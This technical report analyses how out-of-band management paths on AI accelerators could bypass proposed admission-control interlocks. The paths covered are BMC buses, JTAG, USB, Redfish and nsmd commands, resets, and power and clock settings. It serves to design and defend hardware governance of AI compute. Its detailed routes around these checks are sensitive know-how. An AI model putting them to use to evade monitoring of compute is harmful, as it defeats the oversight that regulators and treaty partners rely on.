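# Out-of-band management paths around admission control on AI accelerators

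## What does admission control at the host link check, and what can go around it?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for machine learning, such as NVIDIA's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU). Data centres install thousands of them to train and run large AI models. Admission control is a check that lets only approved code, firmware or data into the chip. Its advocates want it mainly for governance, because if the hardware blocks work that breaks an agreed rule, a regulator or rival state does not have to rely on the owner's account of what the chips are doing.

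The obvious place for the admission control check is the host link, the high-speed connections that carry a workload's code and data. But administrators do much of their work monitoring temperatures, restarting hung machines and updating firmware through separate controllers and slower wires. Commands sent that way may bypass the check.

### How work reaches an accelerator

An accelerator gets its work from the host, a general-purpose processor in the same server that runs the application and the driver, the software that controls the accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the usual process. Developers define a model in a framework such as PyTorch. Kernels, the programs an accelerator runs, describe each GPU's share of the work, and NVIDIA's proprietary drivers turn the kernels into machine instructions.

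The instructions then cross PCIe, the standard connection between a host and the devices in a server. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of it. Code and bulk data move by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads and writes memory without involving the host processor. Commands move by memory-mapped I/O, in which the driver writes to the accelerator's registers as though they were memory addresses. Both travel as packets, each with a header that contains its type, sender and target address. NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection, carries data between accelerators. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne give bandwidths of about 128 gigabytes per second for PCIe, 900 for NVLink and 3,000 for the chip's high-bandwidth memory, which holds the model's weights.

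*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a small accelerator, a matrix-multiplication engine on an FPGA, which is a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure. Each job consists of twelve register writes, which set the addresses of the inputs, weights and output, the matrix sizes, some control settings and finally a start bit. The engine runs whatever its registers hold when the start bit arrives, so a wrong output address sends the result to the wrong place.

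Firmware, the low-level code that runs on small processors inside the accelerator, sits below the kernels. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how an H100 gets part of its firmware. The driver release includes the firmware images. At start-up, the driver puts them in host memory and sends a message to a security processor on the GPU, which verifies NVIDIA's signature before the code may run. This check, called secure boot, allows only firmware signed with an accepted key to run. The GPU can afterwards provide attestation, which is signed evidence of its identity, firmware and settings. An H100's attestation report contains 64 measurement records, which a verifier compares with reference values from NVIDIA.

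### The interlock and its premise

Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which have two main parts. An auditable guarantee processor checks an accelerator's use against agreed rules, such as a limit on the number of operations that go into one model. A secure enclosure, a physical barrier around the hardware, either reveals tampering or responds to it by erasing keys or destroying the chip.

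For stronger guarantees, the proposal puts a component called an interlock directly on the data path. The interlock could log or block incoming data, and encrypt outgoing data so that only chosen accelerators can read it. Since the guarantee processor controls the keys, it could be used to identify which chips form a cluster. The proposal's order-of-magnitude estimate is that encryption on an H100 would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power for PCIe traffic, 3% for NVLink and 11% for the high-bandwidth memory. The accelerator can stay a black box, so inspectors need less knowledge of its internals and less trust in them.

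That advantage depends on the interlock being "the only path for data and instructions to enter the accelerator". An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), likewise requires that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check without wrecking the device.

Petrie and Aarne's appendix on data-centre hardware fits poorly with this premise. It describes the NVL72, an NVIDIA rack of 72 GPUs, with one network between racks, another for storage and the internet, and an out-of-band management network for physical monitoring. The management network works through a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on a server board that monitors, configures and updates the server and controls its power. Their threat model lists six kinds of attack, including firmware vulnerabilities, physical tampering and stolen authorisation keys, but not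 misuse of the management network. They do, however, consider the BMC's module as a possible location for the guarantee processor.

The companion overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), states the premise more broadly. It places the guarantee processor "between the AI chip and the rest of the world", with the chip's memory and other components inside the enclosure. Taken literally, this would mean that every management wire entering the enclosure also ends at the guarantee processor.

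The premise that all workload traffic passes through the interlock is even weaker in the version that Petrie and Aarne recommend for outside developers, which builds the interlock into the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the network between racks. In an NVL72, the host processor sits on the same board as the GPUs it commands, and NVLink leaves the board through its own connections. Neither kernels from that host nor NVLink traffic would cross the interlock. The interlock could detect them only by reading the accelerator's memory over PCIe, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated actor might falsify such reads. Even for workload traffic, engineers would therefore have to check each connection to establish that the interlock is the only path.

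### Which wires, and whose authority

The authority behind a command is separate from the wires that carry it. Workloads use the host link, but cutting any separate management wires may therefore not be enough to secure the accelerator.

In-band management goes through the host's operating system and driver, while out-of-band management goes through a separate controller that works without them. Neither term specifies the physical link. The start-up message that Gu and colleagues traced from the driver to the GPU's security processor uses MCTP, a transport protocol for management messages, and travels over PCIe. A BMC may also be on PCIe. Petrie and Aarne note that the standard server-management module plugs in through PCIe, and that operators might be able to configure such a module to read the accelerator's memory.

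Administrators on the host can also read and change an H100's control registers and memory through address windows on PCIe, unless the GPU is in confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the machine's owner. This access crosses the same link that admission control guards, but a check that covers only kernels and data copies would let all of it through.

Wang and colleagues built a stricter check that examines every PCIe packet. It sorts packets by their header fields, blocks unauthorised ones, and encrypts, verifies or passes through the rest. It can stop a management command if someone has written a rule for it, but writing that rule takes knowledge that NVIDIA does not publish. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values. In confidential-computing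 mode, 0.02% did, which still left 1,042 readable fields. NVIDIA keeps some registers open for management, but no public document explains what each one does. Gu and colleagues do not show that any of them is dangerous, but outsiders cannot show that they are all harmless without documentation.

Commands sent over the slower sideband wires never reach the admission check on the host link, so even perfect rules there cannot block them. A complete scheme therefore needs a list of every wire and, for each one, who may send which commands.

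### What can go around the check

Every bypass introduces new code, changes the accelerator's operating state, or accesses memory and registers directly.

New code mostly means firmware. Gu and colleagues assume an adversary who can update a GPU's firmware or rewrite its VBIOS, the start-up code stored on the card. The main defence is secure boot. Petrie and Aarne would let the guarantee processor assume that a kernel runs as written only if it can trust the accelerator to follow instructions. If secure boot fails and the firmware is altered, the guarantee processor can no longer make that assumption for any kernel. Their fallback is to recompute a random sample of the results, which would catch wrong answers as long as the samples that the guarantee processor reads are genuine.

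A change of operating state can alter clock speeds, power limits, the division of one GPU among several users, or the security mode, without changing the code that runs. An H100 can store its confidential-computing setting in a memory chip attached to the GPU, and a new setting takes effect at the next reset. A reset can also affect admission control. El-Hadedy's prototype gate admits only jobs that a separate authority has approved, and a reset erases the gate's key, the lock on that key and the record of used approvals. Operating state also matters for measurement. Petrie and Aarne suggest power use and performance counters as evidence of what a chip has been doing, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the existing counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces.

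A debug port or another PCIe device may give direct access to an accelerator's memory and registers, bypassing the normal path for submitting work. NVIDIA lets third-party hardware read GPU memory directly, although its current confidential-computing mode blocks this. Someone with direct access could copy model weights or plant data without either action appearing in the interlock's logs.

Sideband management links are too slow to carry the data that a large training run moves between accelerators, so that traffic still has to cross links where an interlock could detect it. But a sideband link can carry a firmware image or a clock setting. The realistic danger is that someone uses it to invalidate the assumptions behind the interlock's check on the faster links.

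### Who is trying to get around it

How much this matters depends on the adversary. A cloud tenant who rents a virtual machine with an accelerator attached chooses the application and often the driver, but normally has no account on the BMC. A check at the host link, together with ordinary cloud isolation, covers most of the routes available to this tenant.

Petrie and Aarne treat a domestically regulated AI developer with its own data centre as a covert adversary, one that cheats only if nobody is likely to notice. Fear of whistleblowers would limit how many people the developer included in the scheme. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees, as one of the larger known cases. Where inspectors make random visits, the developer could do hard-to-hide physical tampering only on as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. A state that secretly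 breaks a treaty could use hundreds of specialists, and it may have helped design the hardware.

Evidence of tampering does not deter a state that breaks the treaty openly. Such a state could put thousands of experts to work on one flaw and then exploit it across its whole fleet. To stop it, the enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could disable the check. Ansari thinks absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard and argues for tamper-evident assurance modeled on nuclear inspections. That approach is sensible against covert cheating, but it would not physically stop an open breach.

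The limits on covert cheating apply most strongly to someone who has to open the server, which the BMC's owner does not need to do. The owner's administrators already hold valid credentials, a management command breaks no seal, and they can send the same command to every server on the management network. The command also looks like maintenance, which is frequent in large clusters, so an inspector learns very little from a reset or firmware update in the logs. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3 model, which used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues.

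Confidential computing protects a tenant's data from a hostile operator. In Gu and colleagues' account, the adversary may use the BMC, flash firmware, and detach GPUs or move them between virtual machines. The tenant's virtual machine, however, keeps full privileges to configure the GPU. When the developer owns the data centre, tenant and operator are the same party, so isolating one from the other protects nobody. Attestation is the part that remains useful, because an outsider can check it, but it has gaps at the level of security that governments might want. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a trusted environment in the host processor, whereas the standard calls for control by the accelerator itself.

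### What exists in 2026

Interlocks remain proposals and prototypes. The 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, and Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari still rated flexHEG designs "requires R&D", a grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

Parts of admission control at the host link already run in laboratories. Wang and colleagues placed their packet filter between a host and five unmodified accelerators, including NVIDIA's A100, and measured a performance overhead of 0.05% to 5.67% on large language models. Ansari calls the overhead of mediating all of a chip's input and output an open question. The packet filter results partly answer it for PCIe, but not for NVLink, which has seven times PCIe's bandwidth on an H100. Wang and colleagues also assume that the accelerator's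 firmware is intact, which excludes one of the main bypasses.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes moving enforcement inside the chip, using thousands of small security blocks that each need regular authorisation to keep working. These blocks would work the same way whichever wire a command came in on. However, they would control only whether the chip may run, not what it runs, and they could appear only in new generations of hardware.

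El-Hadedy's gate, published in November 2026, comes closest to making the "only path" premise true. The chip is wired so that the processor can reach the gate but has no address for the accelerator's registers. In tests with a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. It raised the time to start a job from about 3 to 13 microseconds. The device is a modest embedded chip, very different from a data-centre GPU. El-Hadedy leaves reset, clock and configuration outside the gate. Software on the processor can change all three on this family of chips, so a real product would have to reserve them for trusted code.

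## Which other connections reach an accelerator?

Besides the host link, a data-centre accelerator usually has at least one slow management bus and a debug port, and often several more wires. The most detailed public list of these connections comes from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group whose members share designs for data-centre hardware. Its OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) is a circuit board that holds one or more accelerator chips. All of the module's power and signals pass through two 688-pin connectors, so the pin list shows every electrical connection to the module.

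### The wires on one module

The Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Design Specification v1.5* (2022) already had most of the management wires that exist today. The Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*, a draft from March 2023, keeps them and adds I3C, a faster successor to I2C that can use the same pins. The newest version that the Open Compute Project lists is v1.0 of release 2.0, from September 2023. The March draft provides for these connections:

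| Connection | Status | Use |
|---|---|---|
| SMBus, I2C or I3C from the BMC | Required | Monitoring, settings, firmware updates |
| First JTAG port | Required | Debugging |
| Second I2C, I3C or SMBus, driven by the module | Optional, but required for scale-out | Reading the baseboard's identity data |
| Second JTAG port | Optional | Debugging |
| UART, a simple serial port | Optional | Text console |
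| MCTP over PCIe | Optional | Management messages on the host link |
| Links between neighbouring modules | Optional | Vendor-specific management |

The requirements apply to the module, but the designer of the board underneath decides where each wire goes. A required JTAG port might therefore end at a connector inside the chassis, at the BMC or nowhere. An inspector who knows that a product complies with the standard still has to trace the wires on the particular server.

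Some pins have a single purpose and carry no messages. One resets the module, and another triggers an emergency cut in power. Two more together select one of four power levels. Others put the module into manufacturing mode, firmware recovery or an electrical compliance test. A packet filter has nothing to inspect on these pins because the command is just a voltage. The list also includes 15 test pins with no stated function, and only the module's vendor can say what they do on a given product.

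Links between neighbouring modules also reach an accelerator. In v1.5 of its specification, the Open Compute Project routes these links in a ring, with link 0 on one module wired to link 1 on the next. Their traffic passes between accelerators without going through the host or the BMC, so a monitor at either would miss it.

NVIDIA's H100 modules for large servers use the company's own SXM connector, so the Open Compute pin list is only a guide to what they may contain. The baseboards are more closely related, because NVIDIA gave the Open Compute Project the physical specification of its eight-GPU H100 baseboard. The project's *NVIDIA Contributes H100 Tensor Core-based HGX Baseboard Physical Spec to OCP OAI* announced that version 2.0 of the open baseboard would build on that specification.

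### A card and a baseboard

Accelerators come in two common packages with quite different management wiring. A PCIe card plugs into a slot in an ordinary server. An eight-accelerator baseboard has its own switches and fills much of a machine.

*OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, sets out a common way to manage both packages. On a card, a small memory chip stores the manufacturer, model and serial number, and a satellite controller reads the sensors and applies settings for all the card's accelerators. The server's BMC reaches both chips over I2C or I3C, through pins in the card's PCIe slot.

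The slot also has five pins for JTAG, but not every card uses them. NVIDIA's *PCI Express Pins Description* assigns all five to JTAG on one model of BlueField network-processor card, while NVIDIA's *PCI Express Interface* marks the same five as not connected on another, the BlueField-3. The slot looks the same either way, so an inspector needs the pin table for the exact model or has to measure the pins.

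A baseboard has PCIe switches, fast links between the accelerators, and retimers, which are chips that restore weakened signals. Blocker and colleagues expect such a board to have its own management controller with two connections to the rest of the server. One is a network connection for Redfish, the web interface that administrators and their software use. Firmware updates for the board go through Redfish. The other is an I2C or I3C bus for readings that the server needs often, such as temperatures for controlling the fans.

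*GPU Profile Use Cases*, from DMTF, the standards body behind Redfish, MCTP and PLDM, calls this second controller an "Accelerator Management Controller". NVIDIA usually calls it the HMC. Two Lenovo documents show where it sits in a server built around NVIDIA's GB200-NVL4 board. *Host board connectors* lists two HMC connectors on the host board and a sideband connector that leads to the GPU board. *GB200-NVL4 board connectors* lists a connector for an HMC module on the GPU board itself. If the controller is a plug-in module, a technician could replace it without replacing the GPUs, and an inspector would have to check its identity separately. The GPU board also has a reserved connector for NC-SI, a standard that lets a BMC share a server's network port. An inspector would want to confirm that this connector is not in use.

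One controller on the baseboard handles management for all eight accelerators, so it is a natural place for a defender to add a check. But anyone who gains control of it has a route to all eight.

In NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, the GPUs sit in compute trays, and the NVLink switches that connect them sit in nine separate trays. Each switch tray has its own BMC and a small processor that runs NVIDIA's switch software. An interlock beside the GPU would not cover these controllers, although they manage the equipment that determines which GPUs can exchange data. A scheme that limits cluster size would have to include the switch trays in its inventory.

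### From the administrator to the chip

Administrators rarely address an accelerator directly. Their requests usually pass through the BMC and then the satellite controller. Redfish covers the step from the administrator to the BMC. Beyond the BMC, PLDM defines the content of each message, and MCTP provides the addressing that gets it to the right device. The messages can travel over SMBus or several other physical links.

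The chain must be set up before it can carry a request. When the server powers on, the BMC finds each device on the management bus and gives it an address, called an endpoint ID. If a device bridges to others, the BMC gives it a pool of addresses to assign to them. The BMC can then check each device's identity with SPDM and query what it can monitor or control. Blocker and colleagues want devices ready within 60 seconds of power-on and note that discovery typically finishes before the host's operating system has booted.

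An admission check that loads with the operating system or the accelerator's driver starts after the first management traffic, when the BMC may already have changed a setting. To cover this period, the check must be active from power-on, which in practice means building it into hardware or early firmware. The BMC also repeats discovery after its own reset and when a device joins a running system, so a filter with a fixed list of addresses could become outdated while the accelerator is still working.

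Suppose that an administrator wants to limit a PCIe card to 300 watts. The request would go through five steps:

1. The administrator's software sends a web request to the BMC's Redfish service. The request identifies the card's power limit by something like a web address and includes the new value. The BMC checks that the account has permission to make the change.
2. The BMC looks up the matching effector, PLDM's term for anything a controller can set. In an example from Blocker and colleagues, the card's power cap is effector number 50, with watts as its unit.
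3. The BMC writes a PLDM Type 2 message that contains the effector's number and the new value. It puts a four-byte MCTP header in front, with the protocol version, the destination, the source, and some flags that keep packets in order and match replies to requests.
4. SMBus carries the packet to the satellite controller, which applies the limit through the vendor's own internal connections.
5. The satellite controller returns a code for success or failure, and the BMC converts it into a Redfish reply.

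Only the first step involves an account. The MCTP header contains a source address but no password or signature, so it can't prove that an administrator approved the command. Without further protection, a satellite controller would treat a packet from a compromised BMC like any other. SPDM can partly address this by setting up protected sessions, but a compromised BMC could hold a valid session too.

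On a baseboard, the request passes through Redfish twice, because the server's BMC forwards it to the baseboard's controller. Administrators may not notice this forwarding. *Aggregating the Redfish Model for Expansion Modules* (Raineri and Ramachandran, 2025) explains that the BMC merges the baseboard's list of resources into its own. Vendors have done this differently. In the paper's example, one vendor lists the GPUs under a separate system for the baseboard, while another lists them beside the server's main processor. A rule that blocks changes at the address one vendor uses would miss the equivalent GPU on the other vendor's server. The DMTF has published guidance to make the merging consistent, but a scheme would still need to confirm that each product follows it.

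If the baseboard's network connection runs only to the BMC, a check there covers all Redfish traffic to the board. If it also reaches a switch on the management network, an administrator could bypass the BMC and that check.

Besides actions for reading sensors and changing settings, Redfish on a baseboard can offer actions that inject errors into an accelerator's memory. Blocker and colleagues describe such actions for reliability testing, with the error placed at a chosen address. Operators have good reason to test how their software handles memory faults, but a filter that allows all "maintenance" commands would also allow these actions.

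Vendors also need messages that PLDM does not define. Blocker and colleagues call a vendor-specific route "unavoidable" and propose a common format for it. The format's two-byte message type field allows 65,536 types per vendor, and a filter needs the vendor's documentation to interpret any of them. In version 0.5 of the document, a list and the text beside it give opposite meanings to the bit in the common format that separates requests from responses, so a filter built from the wrong definition would mistake requests for responses.

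Code that Aghera (2025) contributed to OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware project, implements the format for NVIDIA. Comments in the code refer to version 1 of the specification, so anyone writing filter rules should work from that version.

### Messages over PCIe and USB

MCTP is independent of the underlying connection, and DMTF's *Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) Host Interface Specification* (2025) refers to versions for SMBus/I2C, I3C, PCIe and USB, among others. DMTF released a draft revision of the USB version, *Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) Universal Serial Bus (USB) Transport Binding Specification* (2026), for public comment in March 2026.

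Over PCIe, management messages travel on the same wires as the workload's traffic but have their own packet type. Wang and colleagues' packet filter could recognise and block these messages, but only if they pass through it. Baseboards contain PCIe switches, and a BMC might connect to one of them. If the filter sits between the host and the switch, a message from the BMC could go through the switch to the accelerator and bypass the filter. A filter directly beside each accelerator would avoid this problem but would require eight filters per baseboard.

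USB traffic doesn't cross the host link, so a PCIe filter can't block it. USB can also carry far more data than SMBus, which weakens the assumption that management connections are too slow to move much data.

### The link between the host and the BMC

On many servers, software on the host can reach these paths even though they are called "out-of-band". NVIDIA's DGX machines, for example, have an internal network link between the host and the BMC. The link appears in the host's operating system as an ordinary network interface, and software on the host can send Redfish requests over it.

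Unplugging the BMC from the management network does not isolate it, because software on the host can still send it a request over the internal link. The BMC can then pass the command to the accelerator over SMBus. The command goes from the host to the accelerator, as normal workload traffic does, but bypasses the interlock between them. Redfish normally requires a login, which would stop a cloud tenant but not a developer that owns the server.

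The DMTF has also standardised a more direct connection, the MCTP Host Interface, which lets software on the host join the management controller's network inside the machine without going through Redfish. The server's firmware can describe the interface in the same tables it uses for other built-in hardware, so the operating system can find it as a device. The 2025 version covers I2C and SMBus, I3C, USB, serial lines and two kinds of shared-memory channel. A server may have several management controllers, each with its own network and host interface.

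Such links have ordinary uses, such as letting software on the host report its state to the BMC and letting an administrator manage a machine without going to another network. Arm's *Server Base Manageability Requirements* (2024) specify interfaces between the host's processor and the BMC as part of a standard server, so removing all such links would depart from normal practice. A defender who keeps them has to treat the host as another possible source of management commands.

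### How the vendors differ

Public documents on four vendors' products show the same basic chain with different amounts of machinery in it.

AMD's Alveo cards have one of the simplest arrangements, in which firmware on a satellite controller communicates with the server's BMC over the SMBus pins in the PCIe slot. AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC* covers about a dozen cards, including the U200 and the V70, and describes two protocols for those pins: the standard PLDM over MCTP and an older one with commands specific to Alveo. A filter that handles only PLDM over MCTP would therefore miss the Alveo commands, even though both protocols use the same two wires.

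Graphcore's IPU-M2000, a separate box that contains the company's own AI processors, has a full BMC inside it. According to Graphcore's *IPU-M2000 BMC specification*, the BMC subsystem includes a common commercial BMC chip, a reconfigurable chip, a USB port and two gigabit Ethernet ports. Administrators can use a command line, a graphical interface, a general web interface, Redfish, or IPMI, an older management protocol. A check on PCIe in the neighbouring server would not detect access through any of these interfaces. The operator has to set separate rules for each of the five or switch it off.

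NVIDIA's large baseboards have a satellite controller between the BMC and the GPUs. Google publishes BMC code that shows some of the messages. It defines queries for a GPU's power limits and its graphics and memory clocks, and for the rack's identity, the slot number and the type of NVLink peer. These queries only read values, so they do not establish what the BMC can set. The location queries could help a verifier compare a GPU's reported location with the one its owner declared, but that evidence would only be as trustworthy as the firmware that produced it.

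A company other than the accelerator's maker may write the BMC's software. AMI supplies BMC firmware to server makers and sells an add-on that extends it to NVIDIA's accelerator boards, according to its *NVIDIA GPGPU AP Data Sheet*. A verifier who trusts NVIDIA's firmware would still have to assess AMI's firmware and the server maker's changes to it.

Intel's Gaudi 3 comes closest to the open standard. Supermicro's *PCIe Interface* describes the HL-325L, a Gaudi 3 module, as compliant with version 2.0 of the Open Compute module specification. The module should therefore have the required management bus and JTAG port, but compliance does not show which optional connections Intel included or where Supermicro's board routes them.

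### How much the wires can carry

The speed of these connections limits what someone could do with them. An SMBus transfer takes nine clock cycles per byte, eight for the data and one for an acknowledgement. At 1 MHz, the rate the Open Compute Project prefers, this gives about 111,000 bytes per second. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 140 gigabytes of weights. Sending them over this bus would take about 15 days.

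The table extends the same arithmetic to other connections. All times are the author's calculations, before protocol overhead.

| Connection | Bytes per second | 1 MB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMBus at 100 kHz | 11,000 | 90 seconds | 146 days |
| UART at 115,200 baud | 11,500 | 87 seconds | 141 days |
| SMBus at 1 MHz | 111,000 | 9 seconds | 15 days |
| JTAG at 10 MHz | 1.25 million | 0.8 seconds | 31 hours |
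| I3C at 12.5 MHz | 1.4 million | 0.7 seconds | 28 hours |
| USB 2.0 at 480 Mbit/s | 60 million | 0.02 seconds | 39 minutes |
| PCIe on an H100, one direction | 64 billion | 16 microseconds | 2 seconds |

The UART figure uses the Open Compute rate and ten bits per byte. The I3C and USB figures use the basic maximum rates in those standards, and real devices may be slower. JTAG has no single speed, so 10 MHz is only an example. The PCIe row uses half of the H100's 128 gigabytes per second because that total counts both directions.

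At 1 MHz, SMBus can carry a 20-byte command in about 0.2 milliseconds and a 10-megabyte firmware image in a minute and a half. It is too slow to feed a large training run, and the other management wires in the table are also far slower than NVLink.

Slow connections give less protection against loading a finished model than against training one. If each of eight accelerators had its own SMBus connection and received an eighth of the weights, loading would take less than two days instead of 15. A single USB 2.0 connection could deliver all the weights in under an hour. Such speeds would be far too slow for training but acceptable to someone who wanted to load a forbidden model once and run it for months. A scheme that relies on slow connections should therefore set a speed limit for each one and check that it holds, especially where the BMC uses USB.

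Once a model is in memory, using it requires transferring very little data. A token, the unit of text a language model processes, averages about four characters in English, so a 1 MHz SMBus connection could carry roughly 28,000 tokens per second. That is enough bandwidth to send prompts and collect answers over a management bus, but the accelerator would also need to run code that accepts prompts from that bus. PLDM's monitoring and control messages do not provide this, but altered firmware might.

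## Which clocks, power limits and partitions can be changed out-of-band, and why does it matter?

A new power limit or clock speed fits in one short message, so a slow management connection does not prevent the change. Data-centre operators change these settings routinely, often to stay within the electricity a building can supply. The changes become a problem for admission control when a guarantee assumes a particular setting. For example, a meter that estimates a chip's work from its running time has to assume a clock speed.

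The Google queries mentioned earlier only read a GPU's power limits and clocks, but NVIDIA's management software can also set them. NVIDIA's *nsmd* is the source code of the Nvidia System Management Daemon, a program that runs on a management controller and exchanges messages with GPUs. One of its files, *platform environmental*, defines separate commands for reading and setting power limits, clock limits and the mode that divides one GPU into several. A particular GPU may reject some of these commands, so an inspector would have to check each model.

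Secure boot limits what the commands can do. As long as a GPU runs NVIDIA's signed firmware, a command can only select a value or mode that the firmware allows.

| Setting | Out-of-band control | After a reset | Remaining bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cap | Redfish, PLDM, nsmd | Test on the product | Minimum and maximum watts |
| Workload power profile | Redfish, nsmd | Test on the product | Profiles that the GPU supports |
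| Clock limit | nsmd | Message has a persistence option | Minimum and maximum clock |
| Division into instances (MIG) | nsmd | Message has no persistence option | Modes that the GPU supports |
| NVLink partition | Switch software | Test on the product | GPUs on the same switches |
| Reset | Redfish, PLDM, nsmd | Not applicable | Some controller resets unavailable |

### Power caps

The power cap is the most standardised of these settings. Blocker and colleagues require an accelerator card to let the BMC set a cap for the whole card through PLDM, if the hardware supports one. A separate cap for each GPU on the card is optional. Their minimum list of controls has no clock setting, so a compliant card could still give the BMC no control over clocks.

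On NVIDIA's DGX servers, out-of-band changes usually go through Redfish. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* documents how the Domain Power Service, software that manages power across many servers, uses it. On a DGX B200, the service logs in to the BMC and sets a new power limit for one GPU. In NVIDIA's example, the default is 700 watts, the allowed range is 200 to 1,000 watts, and a request for 50 watts fails with an out-of-range error. GB200 systems add a second cap for each module of processors and GPUs, with an example range of 1,500 to 3,000 watts.

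Raising the power cap from 700 to 1,000 watts lets the GPU draw up to 43% more power. The gain in speed is smaller, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage, and power rises roughly with the clock speed times the square of the voltage. If voltage and clock speed rise in proportion, 43% more power allows a clock about 13% faster.

The out-of-range error does not show which controller rejected the request. If only the BMC checks the range, a compromised BMC could skip the check. The GPU reports its minimum and maximum to nsmd, so its firmware could enforce them too. A scheme's designers should confirm that it does.

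On the H100 and H200, the Domain Power Service sets a power budget for the whole server and divides it among the processors, memory and GPUs. NVIDIA's example allots 5,600 watts to eight GPUs, or 700 each. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, a guide to the DGX B300, describes similar budgets, in which each component has both a limit in watts and a percentage of the budget. The controller generally uses the percentage. In the guide's template, the GPUs have a limit of 5,000 watts but 70% of a 6,000-watt budget, which is 4,200 watts, so a verifier who read only the 5,000-watt limit would record the wrong cap.

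The B300 guide gives a command for reading a single GPU's power limit but none for writing it. The limit may still be writable, because the Domain Power Service documentation lists the B300 among the systems where the service limits power component by component, so anyone writing a filter would need both documents.

The service stores BMC usernames and passwords centrally and maintains long-lived sessions with the servers. Whoever controls the service can therefore change caps on all the servers it manages without logging in to each by hand.

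### Power profiles and smoothing

A workload power profile adjusts a GPU's power behaviour for a particular type of work. On the B200 and later systems, the Domain Power Service can enable or disable profiles through Redfish, and nsmd also has commands to do this. Each profile has a number, and the GPU reports which profiles are supported, requested and in force.

A verifier should rely on the last of these. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a request to enable profiles 0, 1 and 2 succeeds, but the GPU in another example supports eight profiles, none of which are those three. The examples may come from different machines, but a success code is weak evidence that a profile is active. The profile number also does not specify the resulting clock or power limit, so a verifier would need NVIDIA's definition of each profile or measurements taken while that profile is active.

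nsmd can also control power smoothing, which limits sudden rises and falls in a GPU's power use. Thousands of GPUs that start and stop together can strain an electricity supply, so operators have a good reason to use it. NVIDIA's definitions include commands to switch smoothing on or off, select a preset and override its values. One value is a power floor, set as a percentage, which keeps power use up when the work pauses.

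Power smoothing could interfere with a scheme that infers what a chip is doing from its power use, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. Training often alternates between heavy calculation and communication, which can leave a regular pattern in the power readings. Smoothing would flatten some of that pattern without changing the workload. Such a scheme should record the smoothing settings and test its classifier with smoothing on.

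### Clock limits

nsmd's command for setting a clock limit specifies the graphics or memory clock, a minimum and a maximum frequency, and flags that make the limit persistent or clear it. NVIDIA's definitions also let the controller read the lowest and highest limits that the GPU accepts. A persistent limit is useful to a scheme that caps the clock, but someone could also use the persistence flag to make an unwanted limit last.

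NVIDIA's *Overview of nsmtool* describes a command-line tool that runs on the BMC and sends nsmd's messages. Its menu includes commands for setting power limits, and a "raw" mode sends messages that have no named command. Removing a dangerous command from the menu would achieve little, so a filter has to examine the messages themselves.

Administrators can also change clocks in-band. NVIDIA's *Device Commands* lists functions in the company's management library, NVML, that lock the GPU and memory clocks within chosen ranges and set the power limit. The command-line tool nvidia-smi uses this library. A later edition includes a function that changes which operations require administrator rights, so an inspector would still have to check that setting even if ordinary users have no administrator account.

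AMD has a comparable in-band function, which AMD's *Clock, Power and Performance Control* describes as limiting a clock to a chosen set of frequencies. It does not work inside a virtual machine, so a cloud tenant in one could not use it, but a developer that owns the server could.

### When the host and the BMC disagree

Suppose an administrator sets a 1,200 MHz clock limit with nvidia-smi and the BMC then requests 1,800 MHz. NVIDIA's *nsm telemetry cmd*, part of the BMC tool's source code, displays requested and present clock limits separately, and workload profiles also distinguish between requested and enforced. The requested value can differ from the one in effect, but that does not establish whether the administrator's or the BMC's request would take effect.

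The answer matters for a scheme that sets its cap from only one side. If the GPU always applies the lowest ceiling, neither the host nor the BMC can undo the other's cap. If it applies the latest request, either can. Engineers can test which rule the GPU follows by setting a low limit from one side and a high one from the other, in both orders, and measuring the clock under load each time. They should repeat the test after a firmware update and after a reset, because either could change the result.

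nsmd can also query why a GPU has reduced its clock and how long power or heat has held it back. An engineer could use those readings to identify which limit is active, although they come from the same firmware as the clock reading.

### Resets

A reset can erase a limit or a record, though it does not raise a chip's speed. The BMC tool can reset a chosen device on the baseboard through PCIe's reset signal. Through Redfish, the BMC of a DGX B300 can restart or power-cycle the whole system, and an administrator can restore the BMC to its factory settings. NVIDIA does not support three kinds of restart and shutdown for the HMC "for security reasons", but the guide includes a command for power-cycling the chassis.

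Blocker and colleagues require a card's management controller to support both a reset and a reset to defaults. If that controller stores the power cap, a reset to defaults could remove it.

El-Hadedy's gate loses its key and its record of used approvals in a reset. A meter with the same weakness would restart from zero, and the operator could use the same allowance twice. The meter should keep its total in non-volatile memory, and the accelerator should do no work until the meter has reloaded that total. A safeguard that slows the chip should likewise start with the slowdown on.

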